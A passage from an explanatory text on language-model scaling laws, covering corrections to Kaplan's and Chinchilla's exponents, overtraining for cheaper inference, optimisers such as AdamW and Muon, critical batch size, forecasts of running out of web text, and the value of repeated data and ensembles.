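The starting exponents are above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw measurements gave 0.88. Kaplan's team arrived at 0.73 after correcting for batches that were too large for the small models. Porian and colleagues reproduced that figure too, getting 0.717 when they tuned the optimiser but left the last layer and the warm-up as Kaplan had them.

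The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute count, along with the embeddings. Their count would miss about 10% of the compute in Porian's larger models but about 90% in the smallest. As models grow, the uncounted part becomes a smaller share of the total, so the counted part grows faster than the whole model. An exponent based on the counted part is therefore too high.

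Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. For small models, that was about as long as the whole run should have been, or longer. The extra tokens they used to get through the warm-up made them seem to need more data than they do. Larger models were unaffected, so the need for data seemed to grow only slowly with compute. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

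Fixed batches of about 524,000 tokens caused a similar problem, since the best small models would then train for only a few hundred steps. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one of AdamW's internal settings for each model size removed nearly all of the remaining gap. Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann had proposed as the cause, changed the exponent by only 0.03. Decay lowers the loss, and more so in larger runs, but it has little effect on which model size is best.

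Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion almost entirely by calculation. The parameters in the embeddings grow in proportion to a model's width, while the rest grow as the cube of the width. Pearce and Song fitted this relationship to Hoffmann's models:

total parameters = N′ + 47,491 × N′^(1/3)

N′ is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. When N′ is 1 million, embeddings make up 83% of the model's parameters. Their share falls to half at 10 million and to under 4% at 1.5 billion, the top of Kaplan's range.

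Pearce and Song then used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes Kaplan used, and analysed them as Kaplan did, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. The resulting exponent was 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones. Kaplan's method would therefore have given roughly Kaplan's answer even if the Chinchilla formula were exactly true. They checked this by training five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

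Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to embeddings, but in Porian's experiments the last layer accounts for well under half of it. Porian's account is probably more complete, because it starts from Kaplan's raw exponent, includes the warm-up, and rests on experiments with about a thousand times the compute. Both pairs of corrections matter mainly for small models, where Kaplan's team did most of its work. Extrapolating the fitted line then extended the errors to models hundreds of times larger.

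Porian's team tuned its settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured the answer it was checking. The team argues that the effect is small, partly because small models given more tokens already had enough steps to train well under the old settings. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports Hoffmann's recommendation, based on tests of how far it shifts under various changes to the original analysis.

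The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is not universal. Thompson's (2023) running list of proposed ratios includes about 30 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, 190 from the American company Mosaic and 8 from a study of mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek also found that the best split depends on the dataset and attributed this to data quality. Porian and colleagues got close to Hoffmann's exponent on one of the same datasets, and they suspect that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of the text.

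### Why developers overtrain

"Compute-optimal" refers only to training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP for each token it reads or writes, so a smaller model saves compute whenever it is used. Developers therefore train smaller models on far more data than is compute-optimal, which is called overtraining.

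The corrected formula shows how much compute this takes. Every model in the table below has a predicted loss of 2.053. The last column gives the total compute for training the model and then using it to process 10 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | FLOP per token in use | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.7 billion | 0.44 trillion | 19 | 6.0 × 10²² | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | 5.1 × 10²³ |
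| 10 billion | 1.4 trillion | 141 | 8.5 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 7 billion | 3.5 trillion | 499 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| 5 billion | 15.4 trillion | 3,080 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10²³ |

The 10-billion-parameter model takes 41% more compute to train than the larger, compute-optimal model, but less than half as much to run. The savings offset the extra training compute after about 1 trillion tokens of use. A developer who expects to process only 100 billion tokens would use less compute overall with the larger model, while one who expects to process 10 trillion could almost halve total compute by choosing the smaller one.

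Making the model much smaller stops saving compute. The 5-billion-parameter model needs so much training that it uses the most compute of the four, and it would need 35 times as much text as the compute-optimal one. A model with fewer than about 3.3 billion parameters could not reach this loss with any amount of data, because its limited size alone would add too much to the loss.

The bottom row is also the least reliable. Very little of the loss there comes from the data term, so an error of 0.01 in the model-size term could nearly triple the tokens required. The formula also assumes that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. *Skaling* (2026) drops this assumption and combines the two inputs in a way closer to Kaplan's original equation. On one large set of runs, this reduced the Chinchilla formula's prediction errors by about two-thirds for larger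 models and by over half for longer training. The improvement was slight for predictions far outside the fitted range.

Some real models have been trained on far more data than is compute-optimal for their size. AIMultiple's *LLM Scaling Laws* gives about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, or roughly 15 trillion tokens in all. If the corrected formula held for that model, a compute-optimal model of about 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But the larger model would have needed over four times as much compute to run, so after about 12 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have used less compute in total. It seems reasonable to expect that much use of a popular model that anyone can download.

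For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio of tokens to parameters depends on which parameters one counts. In its main pretraining phase, Microsoft AI's 2026 model processed 865 tokens per active parameter but only 31 per parameter overall. The model is heavily overtrained by the active count, which determines how much compute it uses per token. But the inactive experts also store what the model has learned, so a dense model using the same compute per token would presumably have needed many more tokens to reach the same loss, if it could reach it at all.

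## How the optimiser changes the return on data and compute

The Chinchilla formula predicts loss from model size and data alone. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, point out that almost everyone who fits such a formula uses only one optimiser, usually AdamW. But a different optimiser, or better settings for the same one, can give a lower loss with the same model and data. In an extreme case, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026; first released September 2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a comparison of eleven optimisers, found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe from GPT-3 let a model of about 100 million parameters reach the same loss up to twice as fast.

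### From SGD to Muon

Plain SGD works badly when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. A learning rate high enough to make progress in the shallow directions makes the parameters oscillate in the steep ones, and noise in the gradient adds to the oscillation.

Momentum reduces both problems by replacing the gradient with a running average of recent gradients:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

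w ← w − ηm

Here g is the gradient from the current batch, η is the learning rate and β is typically 0.9. If the gradient stays at 1, as it might along the valley floor, m approaches 1. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, as it might between the walls, m ends up alternating between about 0.053 and −0.053. The bouncing shrinks by a factor of 19, while progress along the floor is not slowed.

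Momentum does nothing about gradients that differ greatly in size between parameters. Adam keeps a second running average, of the squared gradient, and divides by its square root. AdamW adds weight decay:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

The small number ε prevents division by zero. (The full rule also corrects m and v for starting at zero.) A parameter with a steady gradient of 10 and one with a steady gradient of 0.01 both move by about η per step, whereas SGD would move the first parameter 1,000 times as far as the second. A parameter whose gradient keeps changing sign moves very little.

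The last term, ηλw, is the weight decay. It pulls every parameter towards zero by a fixed fraction at each step. In one of Wen's small models the best settings were η = 0.008 and λ = 0.1, so each step at the peak learning rate removed 0.08% of a weight. At that rate, the decay would halve a weight with no gradient in about 870 steps. Weight decay stops weights from growing so large that each update changes them by only a tiny fraction. In plain Adam, developers added the decay to the gradient, so dividing by √v weakened it for the parameters with the largest gradients. AdamW applies the decay separately. Wen and colleagues found that every optimiser they tested needed some weight decay, though the best strength ranged from about 0.1 for AdamW to 0.6 for Lion, an optimiser that uses less memory. Much stronger decay can also help when a developer has to train on the same text many times.

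AdamW treats each parameter separately, although most parameters belong to matrices whose entries work together. Suppose the average gradient for a two-by-two matrix has the rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5). This gradient is the sum of a strong pattern, of strength 10, in which all four entries have the same sign, and a weak pattern, of strength 1, in which the diagonal entries have the opposite sign to the others. If the gradient is steady, AdamW moves all four entries by the same amount, so the update contains only the strong pattern.

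Muon is designed to keep such weak patterns. It computes a momentum matrix M as above, and then makes all the patterns in it equally strong. In mathematical terms, any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths, called singular values. Muon replaces every singular value with 1, which leaves UVᵀ. In the example the result has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), in which both patterns have equal strength. The update to a weight matrix W is then

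W ← W − η × UVᵀ − ηλW

Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with repeated matrix multiplications, a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, give the standard coefficients. Muon first scales the matrix so that its singular values are at most 1, then applies this step five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

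Each step changes a singular value s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After scaling, the singular values in the example are 0.995 and 0.0995. Over five steps, the smaller one becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.10 and then 0.71, while the larger one ends at 0.70, which removes the tenfold difference between them. Both end nearer 0.7 than 1, but a slightly higher learning rate makes up for that.

Muon applies only to the weight matrices in a network's hidden layers, so developers still use AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and parameters that are not matrices. Two related optimisers, Shampoo and SOAP, also work on whole matrices. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients, and SOAP runs Adam in the coordinate system that those matrices define.

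### Schedules, and settings that depend on size

Each of these rules needs a learning rate, and the best rate changes during a run. Early gradients are large and erratic, so runs begin with a warm-up. Later, noise would keep the parameters moving around the minimum if the rate stayed constant, and lowering the rate lets them settle.

The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate smoothly from the end of warm-up to the end of the run, so the developer must fix the run's length in advance. A warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. Volkova's team, for example, used 5% of each run for warm-up and 20% for decay. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, avoided decay by keeping a running average of the model's parameters and evaluating that average. This method matched the other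 two schedules, especially with large batches, and let them stop a run whenever it reached the target loss.

The best learning rate also depends on the width of the model. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. One AdamW step changes every weight by about the learning rate, η. Because the gradient is proportional to the inputs, these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the output of a unit with d inputs of size 1 changes by about η × d. With η = 0.001, the output changes by about 1 at a width of 1,000 and 8 at a width of 8,000, so a rate that works well in the smaller model could make the larger one unstable.

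The remedy is to make AdamW's learning rate for these layers proportional to 1/d. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used maximal update parameterisation (μP) to derive corresponding rules for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo. Muon's learning rate is proportional to √(outputs/inputs), so it can stay the same when both grow together. This follows from the orthogonalisation, which already limits how much an update can change the layer's output. Qiu's team also found that the fraction of each weight removed per step should fall roughly as 1/width.

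These rules let a developer save compute by tuning a small model and transferring the settings to a large one. But they are derived for infinitely wide networks, and for some matrix-based optimisers the best learning rate still drifted at realistic widths. Qiu's team reduced the drift by splitting large matrices into blocks and directly limiting the size of each update.

Longer runs also need lower learning rates. In *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) found that Adam's best learning rate fell with the amount of data, D, as about D^−0.25 in a single-layer model. They cite an exponent of −0.32 for language-model pretraining, so the best rate would be about a quarter as high with a hundred times more data.

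### Batch size and the noise in the gradient

The variance of the gradient estimate falls as 1/B, where B is the number of examples in a batch. A larger batch therefore allows a larger step, but each step uses more data and compute. Once the estimate is accurate enough, adding more examples to the batch helps little.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where this happens. They approximated the loss around the current parameters by a quadratic curve and chose the best step size for each batch size. The expected improvement from one step is then

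ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

ΔL_max is the improvement with a perfectly accurate gradient, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. If the curvature is the same in all directions, B_noise is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all parameters and divided by the squared length of the true gradient. A batch of size B_noise gives half the maximum improvement.

In the toy language with seven As to every three Bs, the average gradient at w = 0 is −0.2 and its variance is 0.21, so the noise scale is 0.21/0.04, or about 5 tokens. At w = 0.8, close to the best value of 0.847, the average gradient is only −0.01 but the variance is still 0.21, so the noise scale is about 2,100 tokens. Larger batches therefore become more useful as the model improves. McCandlish's team also saw the noise scale rise during real training runs.

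Over a whole run, their theory gives a trade-off between the number of steps, S, and the number of examples, E, needed to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of steps needed with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. Suppose a model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens, which makes the critical batch size 1 million tokens:

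| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 250,000 | 50,000 | 12.5 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 4 million | 12,500 | 50 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |

For a given model, compute is proportional to the last column. Raising the batch size from 250,000 to 1 million tokens cuts the number of steps by 60% but uses 60% more compute. Raising it from 4 million to 10 million cuts the number of steps by only 12% and more than doubles the compute.

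McCandlish and colleagues say their derivation makes "many unfounded assumptions", so their experiments matter more than the derivation. Across eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and video games, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. Useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of examples for images to millions for an agent playing the game Dota 2.

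A developer who changes the batch size must also change the learning rate. In Lee's one-layer model, the best learning rate rose almost in proportion to the batch size B for SGD, but only as B^0.585 for Adam and B^0.570 for Muon. A published exponent for language models trained with Muon is very close to Lee's, at 0.558.

### How fast a run can finish

A developer with more chips can process a larger batch in the same time, but training steps still have to run one after another. The critical batch size therefore limits how much extra chips can shorten a run.

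Zhang and colleagues measured how this limit changes with scale in models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size more strictly than McCandlish's team, as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more data than an efficient small batch. In the example above, their definition would give a critical batch size of roughly 200,000 tokens instead of 1 million.

When the data grew in proportion to the model, the critical batch size grew as N^0.47. Since D was proportional to N in these runs, it also grew as D^0.47. To find out which input was responsible, Zhang's team then held each of them fixed in turn:

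- With the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, the exponent for model size fell to 0.087. According to the fitted formulas, going from 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters raised the critical batch size from 0.49 to 0.59 million tokens. When the data grew as well, it rose from 0.50 to 1.34 million.
- With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, more data raised the critical batch size about as much as when both inputs grew.

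Data thus accounts for most of the growth. If the two effects multiply, the exponent for data alone would be about 0.38, a little below 0.47. The small effect of model size is harder to explain. McCandlish's team found that the noise scale depends mainly on the loss. A larger model reaches a lower loss on the same data, so one would expect its critical batch size to rise more than this.

With an exponent of 0.47, a hundred times more data allows a batch 8.7 times larger, so the run needs 11.5 times as many steps. Even with unlimited chips, it would take more than 11 times as long unless the developer wasted more compute or made each step faster. A deeper model makes each step slower, because the layers also have to run one after another.

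Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, estimated how such limits constrain a run that must finish in three months. With the technology of the time, runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest to that date, would begin to leave chips waiting for data much more of the time. Runs above about 10³¹ FLOP could not finish in time. Better connections between chips would help by at most a factor of about 100 in their model. Beyond that, developers would need larger batches or networks with fewer, wider layers.

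The estimate depends heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reason from the loss that for compute-optimal models it should grow as about C^(1/6), where C is compute. A thousandfold increase in compute would then raise it by a factor of 3.2. Zhang's exponent implies a factor of about 5 if data grows as the square root of compute. Both figures are very long extrapolations from results on small models.

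### Testing Muon against AdamW

Inventors of new optimisers have often claimed that their methods train models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen's team suspected that many had compared a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned AdamW. They trained models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters on one, two, four and eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. For each optimiser they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They tuned twelve combinations of model size and data this way, but re-tuned only the settings that mattered in the combinations that needed more compute. For the largest model they predicted the best settings from those of the smaller models. They measured each optimiser's speed relative to AdamW as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the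 other optimiser used.

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon, SOAP and other matrix-based methods were faster than those that treat each parameter separately, and were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW in models below 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters they were only about 1.1 times as fast, and they no longer produced better test scores. With the most data, AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten language tasks and Muon 66.98%. A fit to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data, but this extrapolates a long way from a small difference.

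In the same experiments, loss curves for different optimisers sometimes crossed while the learning rate was falling, so a comparison made halfway through a run could pick the wrong optimiser. The ranking also depended on the amount of data. Muon did best at up to four times the Chinchilla amount, but beyond that SOAP and another matrix-based method, Kron, overtook it. A separate benchmark had ranked Muon below some refinements of AdamW. Wen's team attributes much of that disagreement to batch size, because the benchmark's most carefully tuned runs used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, which favour methods that reduce noise.

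Qiu and colleagues suspected that the speedup over AdamW declined with model size because of the hyperparameter settings. They trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, scaling the learning rate and weight decay with model size according to their rules. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW throughout the range. Without this scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

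Small errors in the settings can have this effect because loss changes so slowly with compute. If loss falls as C^−0.05, a model whose loss is 2% too high appears to have wasted about 40% of its compute. This makes Qiu's explanation plausible, but it does not prove that Wen's settings were wrong. Wen's team checked its predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, where they came within 0.003 of the best loss. The team had also concluded that only Muon's learning rate needed to change with scale, whereas Qiu's rules change the weight decay too. A full search of Muon's settings at 1.2 billion parameters would help show whether Wen's were wrong. A lasting factor of 1.4 would save 29% of training compute, against 9% for a factor of 1.1.

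Some evidence comes from much larger models. The Kimi team reported that Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute, and later used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. That run shows that the method works at that size, but nobody has published a run of the same model with a fully tuned AdamW for comparison.

An optimiser that needs fewer tokens does not always need less training time. Akhtar and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on a single A100 chip in October 2026, using language models of 18 and 34 million parameters and image models of 2.7 million. Both optimisers got 23 tuning attempts, and each final comparison used five pairs of runs with matching starting points. Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 pairs. At equal training time, Muon kept its lead on images, but on language AdamW's loss, averaged over the run, was 3% to 7% lower. Muon's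 updates took 56% to 70% of the training time, while AdamW's took 6% to 9%.

Those proportions would be very different in a large run. Orthogonalising a square matrix of width d takes about 30d FLOP per parameter at each step, whatever the batch size. The forward and backward computations take 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so with B tokens per batch, orthogonalising increases computation by a fraction of about 5d/B. This is 47% for Akhtar's larger language model, which has a width of 384 and 4,096 tokens per batch, but 1% for a width of 8,192 and a batch of 4 million tokens. Akhtar's team therefore warns against applying its result to larger models. Its finding about tuning may carry over better. With one randomly chosen configuration, the expected loss of performance was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW, but with ten to choose from it was under 1% for both.

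### A multiplier or a different exponent?

If a better optimiser has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. But if it instead changes an exponent in the scaling law, its advantage grows as models grow, and a forecast based on AdamW runs would underestimate what larger runs could achieve with the new optimiser.

Volkova and colleagues first tried fitting the Chinchilla formula separately to each optimiser. The exponents seemed to differ, with a data exponent of 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon. But removing a single run could change the constants substantially, because a change in A can offset a change in α almost perfectly, and likewise for B and β. AdamW's A came out at 4,966, with an error of 4,612. They therefore kept the constants from AdamW and gave every other optimiser just two numbers of its own:

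L = E + A/(ρ_N × N)^α + B/(ρ_D × D)^β

With ρ_D = 2, for instance, a model learns as much from 1 trillion tokens as AdamW would make it learn from 2 trillion. The team fitted over 250 runs, on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters built to two designs, OLMo and Llama, each with its own dataset. The size multiplier ρ_N was always between 0.95 and 1.02. The data multipliers were much larger:

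| Optimiser | ρ_D, OLMo design | ρ_D, Llama design |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.08 ± 0.08 | 1.41 ± 0.08 |
| Scion (related to Muon) | 1.99 ± 0.13 | 1.73 ± 0.09 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 1.16 ± 0.13 |
| SOAP | 2.57 ± 0.25 | 1.75 ± 0.13 |

In this formula, a data multiplier of 1.41 has exactly the same effect as 1.41 times as much compute, provided the developer re-divides the compute budget between model size and training tokens. With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, the compute-optimal model becomes about 19% larger and trains on about 16% fewer tokens. Qiu's team also found that the compute-optimal model is larger with matrix-based optimisers.

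The differences between the columns suggest that the multiplier depends on the model and data as well as the optimiser. Some of the OLMo figures are well above 1.4, the maximum Wen's team found, perhaps because Volkova's team tuned most settings only on its smallest model. When Volkova's team measured running time instead of tokens on the OLMo models, Muon's multiplier fell from 2.08 to 1.01, although its size multiplier rose to 1.22.

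Volkova's method assumes that the exponents are equal, so its results cannot establish that they are. When the team fitted the shared-exponent formula and the separate formulas to models below 1 billion parameters, the shared formula predicted losses at 1.5 billion parameters with less than half the error. Within the measured range, though, its reported errors for the OLMo models were roughly 20 times those of the separate fits. The shared formula is probably safer for planning a somewhat larger run, but it may hide real differences in slope.

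Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, did find different exponents, but in random-feature regression, a much simpler setting where the network has one hidden layer of fixed random weights and training adjusts only the output weights. Their data varied a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, which was meant to resemble natural language. As the network grew, error fell with an exponent of 0.12 for plain gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon. The natural gradient, which fully corrects for the differences between directions, also gave 0.31.

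The proposed explanation is that gradient descent learns the high-variance directions first and learns the others only partly. Methods that even out the directions learn more of them. When the data varied more equally across directions, the gap between gradient descent and the natural gradient shrank from 0.20 to 0.06, as this explanation predicts.

Part of the gap may come from the length of training. Gradient descent had 2,000 steps at every model size, while the researchers solved for the natural-gradient answer directly. Error from unfinished training remains as the network grows, so it lowers the fitted exponent, just as leaving out the irreducible loss does. The setting also excludes most of what happens in a language model, where the hidden layers learn too. Ramani and Jain say it is an open question whether their result carries over to large models.

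Lee's team studied another simplified model and came to the opposite conclusion. They trained a single layer, like the output layer of a language model, to choose the same answers as a fixed "teacher" layer. One part of the loss arises because the weights are still too small for confident predictions, and the other because noise has turned the weights away from the teacher's direction. With SGD, both parts fell at about the same rate, with exponents near 1/3. With Adam, the first part fell faster (exponent 0.48) and the second much more slowly (0.08).

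A higher learning rate reduces the first part of the loss but increases the second. When the team tuned the learning rate for each amount of data, the two effects balanced and the total loss fell as about D^−0.34 for both optimisers. Five other optimisers, including Muon, gave nearly the same exponent, although one did so only when the batch size was also tuned. The optimisers differed in the constant in front of the power law. Learning-rate schedules also changed only the constant, lowering the loss by 30% to 60%, as long as the peak rate stayed within a realistic range.

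This result shows how comparing optimisers at fixed settings can give different exponents even when the tuned exponents are the same. It agrees with the early experiments of Hestness and colleagues, in which switching from SGD to Adam moved the line without changing its slope much. But Lee's model has one layer and no weight decay, and its weights can grow without limit. The result also doesn't cover the model-size exponent, which Ramani and Jain measured.

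Tests on real language models have not covered a wide enough range to decide between these accounts. Wen's team found that the advantage of matrix-based optimisers grew with the amount of data in small models, which might point to a higher data exponent. But a size multiplier slightly above 1 would produce the same pattern, because AdamW would need ever more data to make up for even a small deficit that data cannot remove. Suppose Muon raised the data exponent from 0.366 to 0.376. A tenfold increase in data would then raise a speed advantage of 1.4 to 1.49, a change about as large as the error margins in Volkova's table, and a thousandfold increase would raise it to 1.69.

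## What compute can do when new text is scarce

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new, a condition that is becoming harder to meet. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute quadruples each year. A developer who has run out of new text can still use compute to train for longer on the old text, train larger models or several models on it, or have a model generate more text.

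### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people. They began with the size of the web and made two adjustments:

- Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text on each, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these out gives 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.
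- Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are gone.
- Developers can repeat text, which makes it worth three to five times as much.

If 20% of the text is good enough to use and repetition multiplies its value by 4, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens. The published estimate is about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. That estimate already includes repetition, so it corresponds to only around 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable text.

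Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training text by weighting two projections equally. One extended the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year, from a base of roughly 10 trillion tokens. The other started from a forecast of training compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter, so that a run of C FLOP uses D = √(20C/6) tokens. In the median projection, a single training run uses the whole stock of text in 2028 and takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The 80% interval for the date is 2026 to 2032.

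Overtraining brings forward the date of full use. At five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, a run with the same compute needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much data, which moves the date to 2027. At 100 times the compute-optimal ratio, the date would have been 2025.

The same team has already revised this forecast once. In 2022 it expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Later experiments showed that models trained on carefully filtered web pages can outperform those trained on books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Evidence that repeating text during training does little harm raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five.

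Published training-set sizes do not settle whether the newer forecast is on course. Epoch AI's list of models gives 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later, a 2.4-fold increase. The Qwen3 figure is about a third of the usable text before repetition. Another year at that rate would give 86 trillion, but Microsoft AI's 2026 model used only 30 trillion in its main phase. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that figure may be an artefact of how it was estimated, because the list gives 23 trillion for the smaller model OpenAI released the same day. Many leading developers keep these numbers secret. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* notes that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 discusses "peak data" and still gives the range 2026 to 2032.

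Progress could continue for a while after developers had used all the available text, because they could keep enlarging their models. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would bring gains equivalent to up to about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before levelling off. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a similar estimate. Starting from the compute-optimal split between model size and data, making the model infinitely large would remove about half of the excess loss, the same reduction as a 49-fold increase in compute would bring.

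Social media and messaging apps are other possible sources, each holding roughly a quadrillion tokens, but this text is mostly private and split among competing companies. Using it would delay the point at which training uses all available text by about a year and a half. Paying people to write is impractical at this scale, because 10 million full-time typists would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

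### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models to measure how useful repeated text is. Two models with 8.7 billion parameters each processed 178 billion tokens. One trained only on new text, and the other made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher. Training for up to four passes made no difference to scores on tests of ability. If loss falls with compute C as C^−0.05, closing a 0.5% gap takes about 10% more compute, so four passes are nearly as good as new text.

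Their formula replaces D in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller, effective number of tokens:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. For 1 trillion unique tokens it gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent new tokens | Value of one more pass, compared with new text |
|---|---|---|---|
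| 1 | 1 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 97% |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 79% |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 36% |
| 64 | 64 trillion | 15.8 trillion | 1% |

Returns fall quickly after about 16 passes, and no amount of repetition makes the text worth more than 16 trillion new tokens.

For a fixed body of text, Muennighoff and colleagues advised using extra compute to increase both the number of parameters and the number of passes over the text, but to increase the passes faster. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A model with 27% fewer parameters than under the Chinchilla split, trained for more passes, reached a lower loss than the model that followed the split.

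The loss predicted by the formula levels off but never rises, whereas the loss in real runs can rise. A model that has seen the same text too often overfits. It memorises details that do not recur elsewhere, and its loss on held-out data rises. This happened in runs of 44 passes, for example, and Muennighoff's team excluded most such runs from the fit.

### Stronger regularisation and several models

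Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They took 200 million tokens from the web and tuned the standard approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both steps helped at first but then led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They estimated the best loss from this approach at 3.75.

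Much of the trouble came from weak regularisation, the general name for methods that discourage overfitting. Developers usually set weight decay, the pull of the parameters towards zero, at 0.1. The best values here were 0.8 for a model of 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest. With these settings, loss fell steadily as models grew:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Here N is in billions. As N grows without limit, the loss approaches 3.43, the curve's asymptote. Kim and colleagues compared methods by their asymptotes, reasoning that a developer with unlimited compute cares only about the loss the curve approaches.

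Ensembling gave a lower loss. An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same text, each with its own random starting values and data order. The developer averages the scores that the models give each token to make a prediction. Suppose one model of the toy language gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 at one position and 0.2 at the next, while a second model gives it 0.2 and then 0.8. Each model has an average loss of 0.92. Averaging their scores gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at both positions, and the loss falls to 0.69.

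An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. As more members of that size were added, the loss approached 3.34, or 3.27 if each member made more passes over the data with less weight decay. Those settings overfit the individual models, but averaging presumably cancels mistakes that the members do not share. The estimated loss fell to 3.17 when both the number and the size of the members grew without limit.

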